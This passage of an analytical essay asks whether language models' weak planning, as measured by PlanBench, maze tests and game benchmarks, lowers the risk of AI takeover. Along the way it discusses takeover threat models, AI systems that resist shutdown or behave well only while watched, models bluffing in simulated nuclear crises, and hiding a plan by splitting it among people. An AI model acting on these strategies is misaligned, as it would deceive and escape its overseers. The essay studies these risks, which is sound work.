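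The skeptic's best argument that the difference between planning and imitating plans matters is that retrieval, even approximate retrieval, should fail in situations unlike anything in the training text. A takeover would be such a situation, because nobody has ever carried one out. The maze models provide some support for this argument. The model trained on loop-free mazes and correct traces solved none of the cave-like mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a model that was trained on complicated mazes and then failed on grids with no walls around the start and goal, often writing until it ran out of space. Those grids would be the easiest of all for a system that had learned to search, because the path is trivial.

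But these were small models with very narrow training, and broader training helped a lot. The best model trained on random walls solved 95% of the caves. Leading models have trained on far more varied material, and their results on new problems don't show the failure the skeptic expects. Corrêa and colleagues' competition tasks were new, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the renamed versions as on the originals. GPT-5's score dropped more, but it still solved many of them. The open problem in mathematics had no published solution to retrieve.

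Kambhampati can reply that the models retrieve small pieces and combine them in new ways, which is what he means by stitching. That may be true, but the retrieval account was informative in 2023 because it predicted that renaming would ruin the models' plans. If retrieval can also produce long valid plans in an unfamiliar vocabulary, and a proof that no mathematician had found, then the account no longer predicts what the models will fail to do.

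These results don't test one of his predictions, that the models will be strongest in areas such as coding and math, where a program can check answers during training and reward the right ones. Blocksworld and the other planning domains are also easy to check, so success there can't show how well the models plan when a program can't check the result. The little evidence from tasks of that kind is mixed. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested succeeded at the engineering, where it is obvious whether the code runs, but did not produce results that the original researchers would accept.

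## Does takeover require the planning that the tests measured?

Premise 1 is that takeover requires planning, and premise 2 is that language models cannot plan. The argument is valid only if "planning" means the same thing in both. If the tests measured a different ability from the one takeover requires, the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true.

### Carlsmith's three properties

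Some of the people most worried about takeover also think it requires planning. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits the worry to AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be good at everything.
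- *Agentic planning*: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.
- *Strategic awareness*: the system's model of the world is accurate and broad enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those judgments in its plans.

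Planning matters for takeover because power helps with almost any objective. A system that can work this out, and whose objectives conflict with ours, has a reason to gain power and resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain it before it threatened everyone.

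By these definitions, PlanBench does not test for a dangerous planner. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Fast Downward solved every PlanBench problem and is no more dangerous than AlphaGo. A language model that writes a good business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it writes the plan in order to achieve something.

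Carlsmith also doesn't require the planning to happen in any particular way inside the system. The process only has to be similar enough to choosing actions with a world model that people can predict the system's behavior by assuming it plans this way. So even if Kambhampati is right that reasoning models stitch together remembered pieces, they could still be planners in Carlsmith's sense.

### Baum's risk analysis

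*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), by Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, contains the fullest argument that weak planning implies a low risk of takeover. The paper lists seven characteristics that AI systems may need for a takeover that ends in catastrophe, and compares them with what language models could do at the time. The first six come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

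| Characteristic | What it means | Baum's view of language models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own cognitive abilities | Some success in narrow areas; far from enough |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals in a complex setting with intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Promising, but the models make things up |
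| Hacking | Exploiting security flaws against human opposition | Useful to human hackers; not autonomous |
| Technology research | Inventing technology that gives it power over people | Useful to human scientists; not autonomous |
| Economic productivity | Earning money, or making human workers unnecessary | Promising, but unlikely to automate the whole economy |
| Dangerous goals | Pursuing goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover | Unclear |

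Baum combines them in a formula:

$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

$R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. $P_T$ is the probability that the systems are able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities $C_1$ to $C_6$. $P_K$ is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if they are able, which depends on their goals, $C_7$. If $P_T$ were 1 in 1,000 and $P_K$ were one half, for example, the risk would be 1 in 2,000. (Baum doesn't put numbers on either.)

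In the formula, $P_K$ can't be more than 1, so the risk can't be more than $P_T$, however bad the systems' goals are. That makes a lack of ability very reassuring, because someone who is sure that a system can't take over doesn't have to settle any arguments about its goals.

Baum calls strategizing "arguably the single most important capability for takeover", and finds it hard to imagine a takeover without a good deal of it. He concludes that the models of the time had a low, "perhaps very low", probability of being capable of takeover. He doesn't call it zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, researchers don't know for certain which abilities a takeover needs, and a model might be hiding its abilities to seem safe. He thinks undiscovered abilities are unlikely because people had studied the models so heavily, and he notes that the suspicion of hiding applies to any AI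 system. A model that failed planning tests on purpose would already have to be strategizing.

The formula doesn't specify how the six capabilities combine. If takeover requires all six, a system that can't strategize has almost no chance of taking over, however well it hacks or persuades. If the capabilities can substitute for one another, weak strategizing lowers the probability but may not bring it near zero. Baum says only that the relationship is complex and that one capability can support another. For example, manipulating an employee can make it easier to break into a company's computers.

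His evidence on strategizing is also too weak to support his conclusion. He defines strategizing as planning against intelligent opposition, but neither of the sources he mainly relies on gives the model an opponent. One is work by Kambhampati's group. The other is a test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob", which becomes "Bob likes Alice". GPT-4 wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

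Baum's practical advice depends less on this. He thinks the models' capabilities did not justify extreme measures, such as a worldwide ban on new models backed by military force, and that such measures could themselves increase the risk of nuclear war. He recommends watching the seven characteristics and being ready to halt development if they change, because it will be too late to act after a takeover. At least one has changed since 2024, when Baum wrote that language models served only as tools for human hackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not following a human hacker's instructions.

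### Puzzles without opponents

One objection to the argument's use of premise 1 is that a takeover would need strategizing, whereas the tests measured the ability to solve closed puzzles exactly. In classical planning, the next state $\gamma(s,a)$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the planner's own action $a$. With one opponent, it becomes $\gamma(s,a,b)$, where $b$ is the opponent's action, which the planner doesn't choose and may not be able to predict.

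Suppose an opponent in Blocksworld can move a block after each of the solver's moves, and wants to stop the solver from building the tower. The six-action plan for three blocks fails as soon as the opponent puts a block back on A. The solver needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, or a good guess about which moves are likely. If there are several players who can also talk, form alliances and lie, the solver has to work out what each of them believes and wants.

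*SPIN-Bench*, a set of tests by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), covers this whole range, from classical planning problems to the negotiation game Diplomacy. The table compares two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and have to infer them from the others' hints.

| Test | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning problems solved | 59% | 13% |
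| Tic-tac-toe games drawn against a solver | 70% | 50% |
| Connect Four moves among the solver's top three | 83% | 87% |
| Chess moves among the solver's top three | 46% | 37% |
| Hanabi with two players, points out of 25 | 16.4 | 6.8 |

o1 solved more than four times as many planning problems as o1-mini but chose slightly worse moves in Connect Four. In Hanabi, on the other hand, the better planner was also much the better player. So planning scores were a poor guide to one game and a reasonable guide to another. Neither model managed even a draw against the solvers in Connect Four or chess. Yao and colleagues also found that o1's reasoning became less coherent when it had to deal with many other players, a problem that no single-player puzzle could have revealed.

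Newer models have performed more convincingly in games against opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

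The models bluffed, predicted each other's moves and kept track of whether their rivals did what they announced. One wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Their results varied a lot with the situation. Claude won all its games against the other two models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won three-quarters with one. No model ever gave way to its opponent, even under acute pressure, although giving way is sometimes the best option in a nuclear crisis.

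Payne calls the deception spontaneous, but the game had players submit a public announcement and a private action separately, which encourages them to make the two differ. It also required the models to assess their opponent before every move. The win rates come from a few games among three models, so they don't show how the models would do against people. For a comparison with people, Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and took little account of differences between opponents. Payne's games make it hard to maintain that language models can't strategize at all, but they don't show how well the models strategize.

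A defender of premise 1 can reply that puzzles are easier than strategizing. Strategizing requires everything Blocksworld does, such as keeping track of the situation and noticing that one step will spoil another, and it adds opponents and uncertainty. A system that fails with complete information and no opponents should do even worse against people. That is a sensible inference about GPT-4, which often lost track of where the blocks were.

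But strategy is easier than a puzzle in one respect, because it rarely has to be exact. One impossible step in Blocksworld invalidates the whole plan, while a negotiator whose first offer fails can make another. So the fewer mistakes a takeover would allow, the more strongly failure at puzzles suggests that a model could not carry one out. A model breaking into computers could make many mistakes, since failed attempts often go unnoticed, but an open attempt to seize power might fail at the first one, because people would see it and respond.

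Success on puzzles doesn't necessarily carry over to takeover either. We can infer little from Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition results about whether it could outmaneuver a government. If the old failures were weak evidence that models couldn't take over, the new successes are weak evidence that they could, for the same reason.

### Planning with help

Another objection is that a language model doesn't have to plan alone. It can call a classical planner, send its plan to an external verifier, consult other models or ask a person. GPT-4 did much better on plain Blocksworld with a verifier. Carlsmith's definition also allows an agentic planner to consist of many parts that don't plan by themselves.

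Baum raises the same objection to his own reassuring result. He cites Meta's 2022 system for Diplomacy, which combined a language model with planning and learning algorithms and played at a human level. The language model could negotiate, and the algorithms made up for its weak strategy. He suggests that language models may contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of larger systems like this, where other kinds of AI supply the strategy. In that case, $C_1$ to $C_6$ in his formula describe the whole system, so testing the language model alone can't determine $P_T$.

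The strongest reason to doubt that outside tools could make up for a model's weak planning is that classical planners and plan checkers need a formal description of the problem. The game Diplomacy can be described this way because it has a rulebook, a fixed map and seven players, but nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of bribing an official or hiding a data center. A model may also plan too poorly to benefit from help. Even correct feedback did little for GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld.

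This answer was better in 2023 than it is now, because GPT-5.4 can write the formal description itself when the rules are available in English. An agent can also do without formal rules where it can try things and see what happens. For example, it can check whether an attack on a computer got in or whether a program crashed. Trial and error doesn't help with a step that can't be repeated or that gives the plan away. So tools make up for poor planning much better in software than in politics or war.

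If a system asks people to help plan a takeover, one of them may realize what the plan is for and tell someone. The system could avoid this by splitting the plan into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different people, but it would then have to know how the pieces fit together, which is the planning ability it supposedly lacks.

### Losing control without a master plan

The third objection is that takeover need not come from a single system plotting to gain power. Baum distinguishes the *rapid* takeover that Bostrom emphasized, in which one system gains enormous abilities and defeats everyone else, from a *gradual* takeover, in which people hand more and more of the economy over to many systems and eventually cannot take it back.

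*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could happen through trial and error. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is less help if you want Bob to work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. In this scenario, AI makes institutions much better at reaching the goals they can measure. For example, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct these problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

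A program that works by trial and error, keeping whichever message wins the most votes, doesn't have to model Bob or predict anything more than one step ahead. But the second part of Christiano's essay describes some AI systems that seek influence, behave well while people are watching, and stop cooperating once people can't recover from a widespread failure. Those systems need a detailed understanding of the world, and a serious planning deficit would hinder them.

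*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about companies. In one, software that gives management advice becomes so good that companies let it run them, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need people. Eventually they use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In another version the software replaces engineers before managers, but the ending is the same because competition drives every version. Making one company's software safe wouldn't change the outcome, since a competitor would take that company's place.

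*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people's position might be weaker than it looks. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies serve people largely because people have money to spend, and people have money because companies need their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a similar reason to keep them content. If AI does the work instead, these reasons disappear, even if no AI system seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no fixed level of competence.

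But all three accounts depend on AI that does its job well, and many of the jobs involve planning. Each of Critch's stories begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better decisions than people about investments and supply chains. Baum argues that poor planning would protect us here too, because models with this weakness are badly suited to automating the entire economy.

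That is a good reply if the weakness is severe. A company wouldn't keep a manager that couldn't arrange deliveries in a workable order. But planning deliveries is a much smaller task than planning a takeover, and companies already use specialized software for it. A gradual handover requires many systems that plan well enough for their own jobs, without any of them needing a plan that ends with humans out of power. At first, people or other programs would catch their mistakes.

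A different reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society heading for disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise set off protests, new laws or open conflict long before machines ran the economy. Carlsmith supports this reply too, since he expects that people would notice and contain AI that doesn't seek power.

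History supports Jedlička's view that people rarely accept such large changes quietly, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The accounts of gradual takeover also address resistance more than he suggests. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them. Christiano expects some countries to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but the governments can't do so without a civil war. Whether people would win these conflicts depends on politics and timing, which planning tests don't measure.

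People can also supply the planning. A government or criminal group might use an AI system that is superb at hacking or persuasion but can't plan, and choose what to attack and when. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could not plan, so the people behind it did all the strategic thinking. A more capable tool could do far more damage in the same way. This would be a takeover by people, since somebody would still control the AI, but it might be no better for everyone else. It would also have weaknesses that a takeover by an independent AI system would not, because a few people can direct only so many operations at once and their messages and payments can expose them.

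### What a planning deficit would block

Suppose that AI systems really did have a lasting planning deficit. How much protection it gave would depend on the route to takeover.

| Route | Planning it needs | Would a deficit block it? |
|---|---|---|
| One system defeats everyone quickly | A long strategy against opponents, with little room for error | Yes, unless other programs supply the planning |
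| A language model combined with planning programs | The same, shared among the parts | Only if the whole combination plans badly |
| Many influence-seeking systems turn on people during a crisis | Enough to behave well until the right moment | Probably, if the deficit is severe |
| Gradual handover of the economy and government | Competent planning within each job | Only if the deficit extends to ordinary work |
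| People use AI to seize power | Little, because people do the planning | No |

How badly a system plans matters as much as the route to takeover. A system that couldn't put five steps in order, even with tools, could neither seize power nor manage an office, and only the last route would remain open. A system that planned well for a day's ordinary work but badly against clever opponents would be unlikely to seize power by itself, but companies would still have strong reasons to give it more work.

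Kambhampati's results did not establish the more severe deficit, since even GPT-4, with help, could plan fairly well in plain Blocksworld. Current agents also complete many software tasks that take a person hours. So any deficit that remains is closer to the milder kind. That kind mainly hinders a rapid takeover by a single system and is much less of an obstacle to a gradual handover.

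## Can the failures of one generation of models tell us about later ones?

A planning deficit in today's models is relevant to future AI systems only if those systems share it, which is premise 3. In the tests from 2022 to 2024, particular models failed particular problems. Inferring that later models would fail too requires a reason to think that something stops them from succeeding.

The critics offered three kinds of reason to expect later models to fail too. A mathematical proof that language models can't solve such problems would be one, and a mechanism that explains the failures and that later models will share would be another. Scores that stay flat while models grow much larger would be weaker evidence, but they would suggest that the missing ability doesn't come with size.

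### Errors that multiply

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplying long numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbors. Each task has many steps that build on one another, though none is planning in the classical sense. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

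Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems like those in its training but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working. Models were right more often when the calculations they needed had appeared in the training data. On one size of multiplication absent from training, 82% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The researchers infer that the models match parts of a problem to parts they have seen, which is close to Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval.

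This is good evidence about GPT-3. The researchers had limited access to GPT-4 and a limited budget, and they invited others to test whether more training would change the result.

They also offer a proof. Let $s_n$ be the chance that a model is still right after $n$ steps. At each step it goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and once it is wrong, it gets back on track with probability at most $c$. Then

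$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c,$$

and as $n$ grows, this upper bound approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.1%, the chance of success on a very long task is at most about 9%.

The conclusion depends on $c$ being much smaller than $\epsilon$. Dziri and colleagues think this is reasonable because they treat recovery as luck, in which a wrong input happens to produce the right output. But a model that rechecks its work can also recover by finding and correcting its errors, which makes $c$ larger. If $\epsilon$ is still 1% and $c$ is 9%, the bound is 90%, however long the task.

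So the proof shows what follows from certain error rates, but it doesn't show that language models must have them. Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any accurate but imperfect system, which would include a person working by hand. They also say that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can in theory express all three tasks. Error rates have since fallen a lot, as GPT-5's long sums showed.

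### A fixed amount of computation per word

Kambhampati's argument about computing time seems to point more to a limit in principle. He and his colleagues wrote that a system that takes constant time per word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

The argument has a sound basis. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another in sequence, however hard the question is.

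Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, review proofs about the limits of transformers that answer immediately. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, such a transformer can't always tell whether one point can be reached from another in a large enough network of points joined by one-way links. Planning has the same form, since states are points, actions are links, and a plan is a route to the goal. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a related limit on calculations needed for tasks like those in *Faith and Fate*, also under a widely accepted but unproved assumption.

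Intermediate steps change this. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you read a long list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A transformer that names the final cup immediately has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, and if the conjecture is true, it can't do this for lists of every length. But if it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step requires only the last position and the next swap. Every word it writes goes back in as input, so the calculation can continue for as long as the text does. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains, $T$ intermediate steps raise the number of calculations a transformer can do in a row to $T$.

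Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the extra steps add for an input of length $n$:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot follow the ball through a list of any length |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; they know of no specific problem where this helps |
| About $n$ | Follow the ball, or imitate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About $n^2$ | Tell whether one point in a network can be reached from another |
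| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in such a number of steps |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that raising the number of intermediate steps from $r(n)$ to $r(n)^{1.01}$ always lets transformers solve some problems they could not solve before. With no limit on steps, they can compute anything that a computer can. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, adds that most modern language models use such intermediate steps.

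These theorems describe what an idealized network could compute with the right internal settings. They show that a fixed amount of computation per word doesn't prevent reasoning models from planning well. They are no evidence that the models do plan well, because they don't show that training will find the right settings. Some limits remain, such as the difficulty of finding shortest plans in Blocksworld, but classical planners and people face those too.

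The computing argument also can't explain why GPT-4 did far worse in Kambhampati's tests when the actions in Blocksworld problems were renamed. Renaming the actions doesn't change the search a problem requires, so a shortage of computation should hurt both versions about equally.

Kambhampati and colleagues had set intermediate steps aside, treating them as a change to the prompt or the training. But developers did change the training. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview wrote more reasoning for renamed problems whose shortest plans had more steps, so it did more computation on the harder renamed problems.

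Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, revived the argument and applied it to agents. They found that a small Llama model performs about 109 billion arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, however hard the question is. They concluded that neither a language model nor an agent can correctly carry out a task that needs more computation than the model's basic operation. But this compares the computation for one word with the computation for a whole task, and a model that writes 1,000 words performs the basic operation 1,000 times.

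Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. They argue that a single step may itself be too hard, but this isn't an obstacle when a task divides into small steps, as stacking blocks does. They also argue that models can't write enough reasoning for many complex tasks. That is true, but the limit comes from the models' token budget, and some of the paper's examples would be too much for an ordinary computer as well, such as checking a route through 20 cities against all of the roughly $10^{17}$ alternatives.

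### Flat scores

The claim that scores weren't improving was partly wrong when Kambhampati and colleagues made it in 2024. They wrote that the choice of language model had little effect, citing tests of OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the table in the same paper shows that scores on plain Blocksworld, without a worked example, ranged from 0.5% for Gemini Pro to 59.3% for Claude 3 Opus.

Ordinary models given the standard prompts kept scoring near zero on the renamed problems, even as they grew larger and improved at almost everything else. This was the critics' best evidence for a lasting limit.

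But a score near zero can hide progress when one wrong action spoils the whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten actions, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the model gets about 0.1% of its plans right. At 70% it gets about 3% right, and at 90% about 35%. The improvement from 50% to 70% would have barely shown in the group's results.

o1-preview then solved more than half of the renamed problems. The skeptics deserve some credit here, because the jump came with a new kind of training, and larger models alone had not produced it. Even in 2025, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning phase, did poorly on competition problems. But the new ingredient was not a distant breakthrough. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had built o1 on a modified version of GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed. It came out seven months after Kambhampati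 and colleagues first published their paper.

### How much should an early failure change a forecast?

Even without a limit of principle, failure is some evidence against future success. A small calculation shows how much, using invented numbers.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a certain line of AI systems will plan well within ten years. You then learn that its early models fail a planning test. If the line is not going to succeed in that time, assume that early failure was certain. Let $f$ be the probability of early failure if the line *is* going to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

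$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{early failure}) = \frac{0.5f}{0.5f + 0.5} = \frac{f}{f+1}.$$

If early failure was 90% likely even on the way to success, your estimate falls only from 50% to about 47%. If it was 40% likely, your estimate falls to about 29%. For your estimate to fall to 1%, early failure would have to be only about 1% likely on the way to success.

For GPT-3 in 2022, a high value of $f$ seems right, because most technologies that eventually work begin by working badly. The flat scores on renamed problems justified a lower value, since models on the way to success would more often have improved somewhat in two years. Several failures in a row are also stronger evidence than one, though they would be stronger still if the models had shared less of their design and training. A careful observer in mid-2024 could reasonably have gone from 50% to 30%, but the same evidence seems too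 weak to justify a figure near zero.

Under Baum's formula, the risk of takeover can't exceed the chance that AI systems become capable of it. A fall of this size therefore matters, but a limit of 29% is still high.

### Doubts about one approach

The calculation covers one line of systems, but premise 3 has to cover every AI system that might matter. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this criticism of the 2023 Munk Debate in *Munk AI debate*. The motion was about AI research and development in general and didn't mention language models or set a deadline, but all four speakers kept arguing about whether language models would lead to dangerous AI and how soon. Byrnes writes that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found that it was due to hit the Earth in 2123.

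Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but he didn't think this justified near-certainty about the whole field. Thirty years earlier, deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had been an obscure part of AI research. Other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and embodied learning, in case those turned out to be what AI was missing. He argued that nobody should be more than 99% confident that a given advance will, or won't, happen within 30 years.

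The 99% figure is Byrnes's, and Mitchell may not have meant anything so strong. She rejected the idea of an existential risk in the foreseeable future without saying how many years that covered. But a confident dismissal still requires a high figure, and the failures of one type of model can't justify one.

Byrnes's expectation that language models would stall also makes his argument harder to dismiss. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10% without relying on language models, so a skeptic could have been completely right about them without refuting his argument. The recent success of reasoning models doesn't show that his estimate was right, either.

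### If AI never becomes powerful enough

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to see what the planning argument would have to achieve. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which can happen in four main ways:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
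- **Cultural plateau.** People ban the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

The claim that AI can't plan well enough to take over is a version of the technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues attribute a closely related argument to Gary Marcus and others, that making language models larger won't produce planning and that general intelligence will require a new design.

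They answer that this objection may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. They are asking whether humanity survives for thousands of years, and a barrier that lasted 30 years would not be enough to ensure that. They also argue that AI might help improve itself, and that millions of human-level AI systems could be dangerous even if none were superintelligent.

They also cite scaling laws, which predict how a model's accuracy improves with computing power, as a reason to expect long-term planning. This argument is weaker because the laws mainly predict how well a model predicts text, and scores on the renamed Blocksworld stayed flat while text prediction improved.

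Cappelen and colleagues' framework also shows how much a technical plateau would lower the chance of destruction. That chance is the probability that all four routes to survival fail, with each route estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each route a 50% chance gets $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Raising only the technical plateau to 90% would reduce the result to about 1%, so a good argument for a plateau would be very reassuring. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% confidence in each of the four routes is inappropriate, given the problems each one faces.

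Their time frame makes the skeptic's task harder than it needs to be in most public arguments. Someone deciding what governments should do this decade may reasonably care more about the next 20 years than the next 2,000. A 20-year delay wouldn't end the danger, but it would give people time to prepare.

### Should policy wait for demonstrated ability?

The skeptics' best reply here is to give up the claim that AI will never plan well and argue instead that attention and policy should follow what systems have demonstrably done. Researchers have predicted humanlike AI for decades, and many of those predictions were too early. Mitchell had made a similar point to Russell. A society that acted on every such forecast would waste effort and neglect harms that are already happening. At the Munk Debate, Mitchell argued that talk of existential risk distracts from problems such as misinformation and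 bias.

Even people who worry about AI have accepted that governments respond to demonstrated danger. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Byrnes separates the size of the risk from the question of what policy to adopt. He thought the risk was very large but mildly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs. He rejects Mitchell's argument about distraction because it assumes the risk is negligible, which was the point in dispute.

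The record of early forecasts is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to expect any particular delay, since forecasts that something is far off can be wrong too. A policy based on the abilities models have demonstrated works only if models show those abilities early enough for people to respond.

The planning deficit supported the claim that GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries were unlikely to carry out a long plan by themselves. It also gave some reason to expect capable planners later rather than sooner. On the renamed problems, the claim held for about two years, from the first tests in 2022 until o1-preview came out in September 2024. A government relying on those tests would have had almost no warning of the change.
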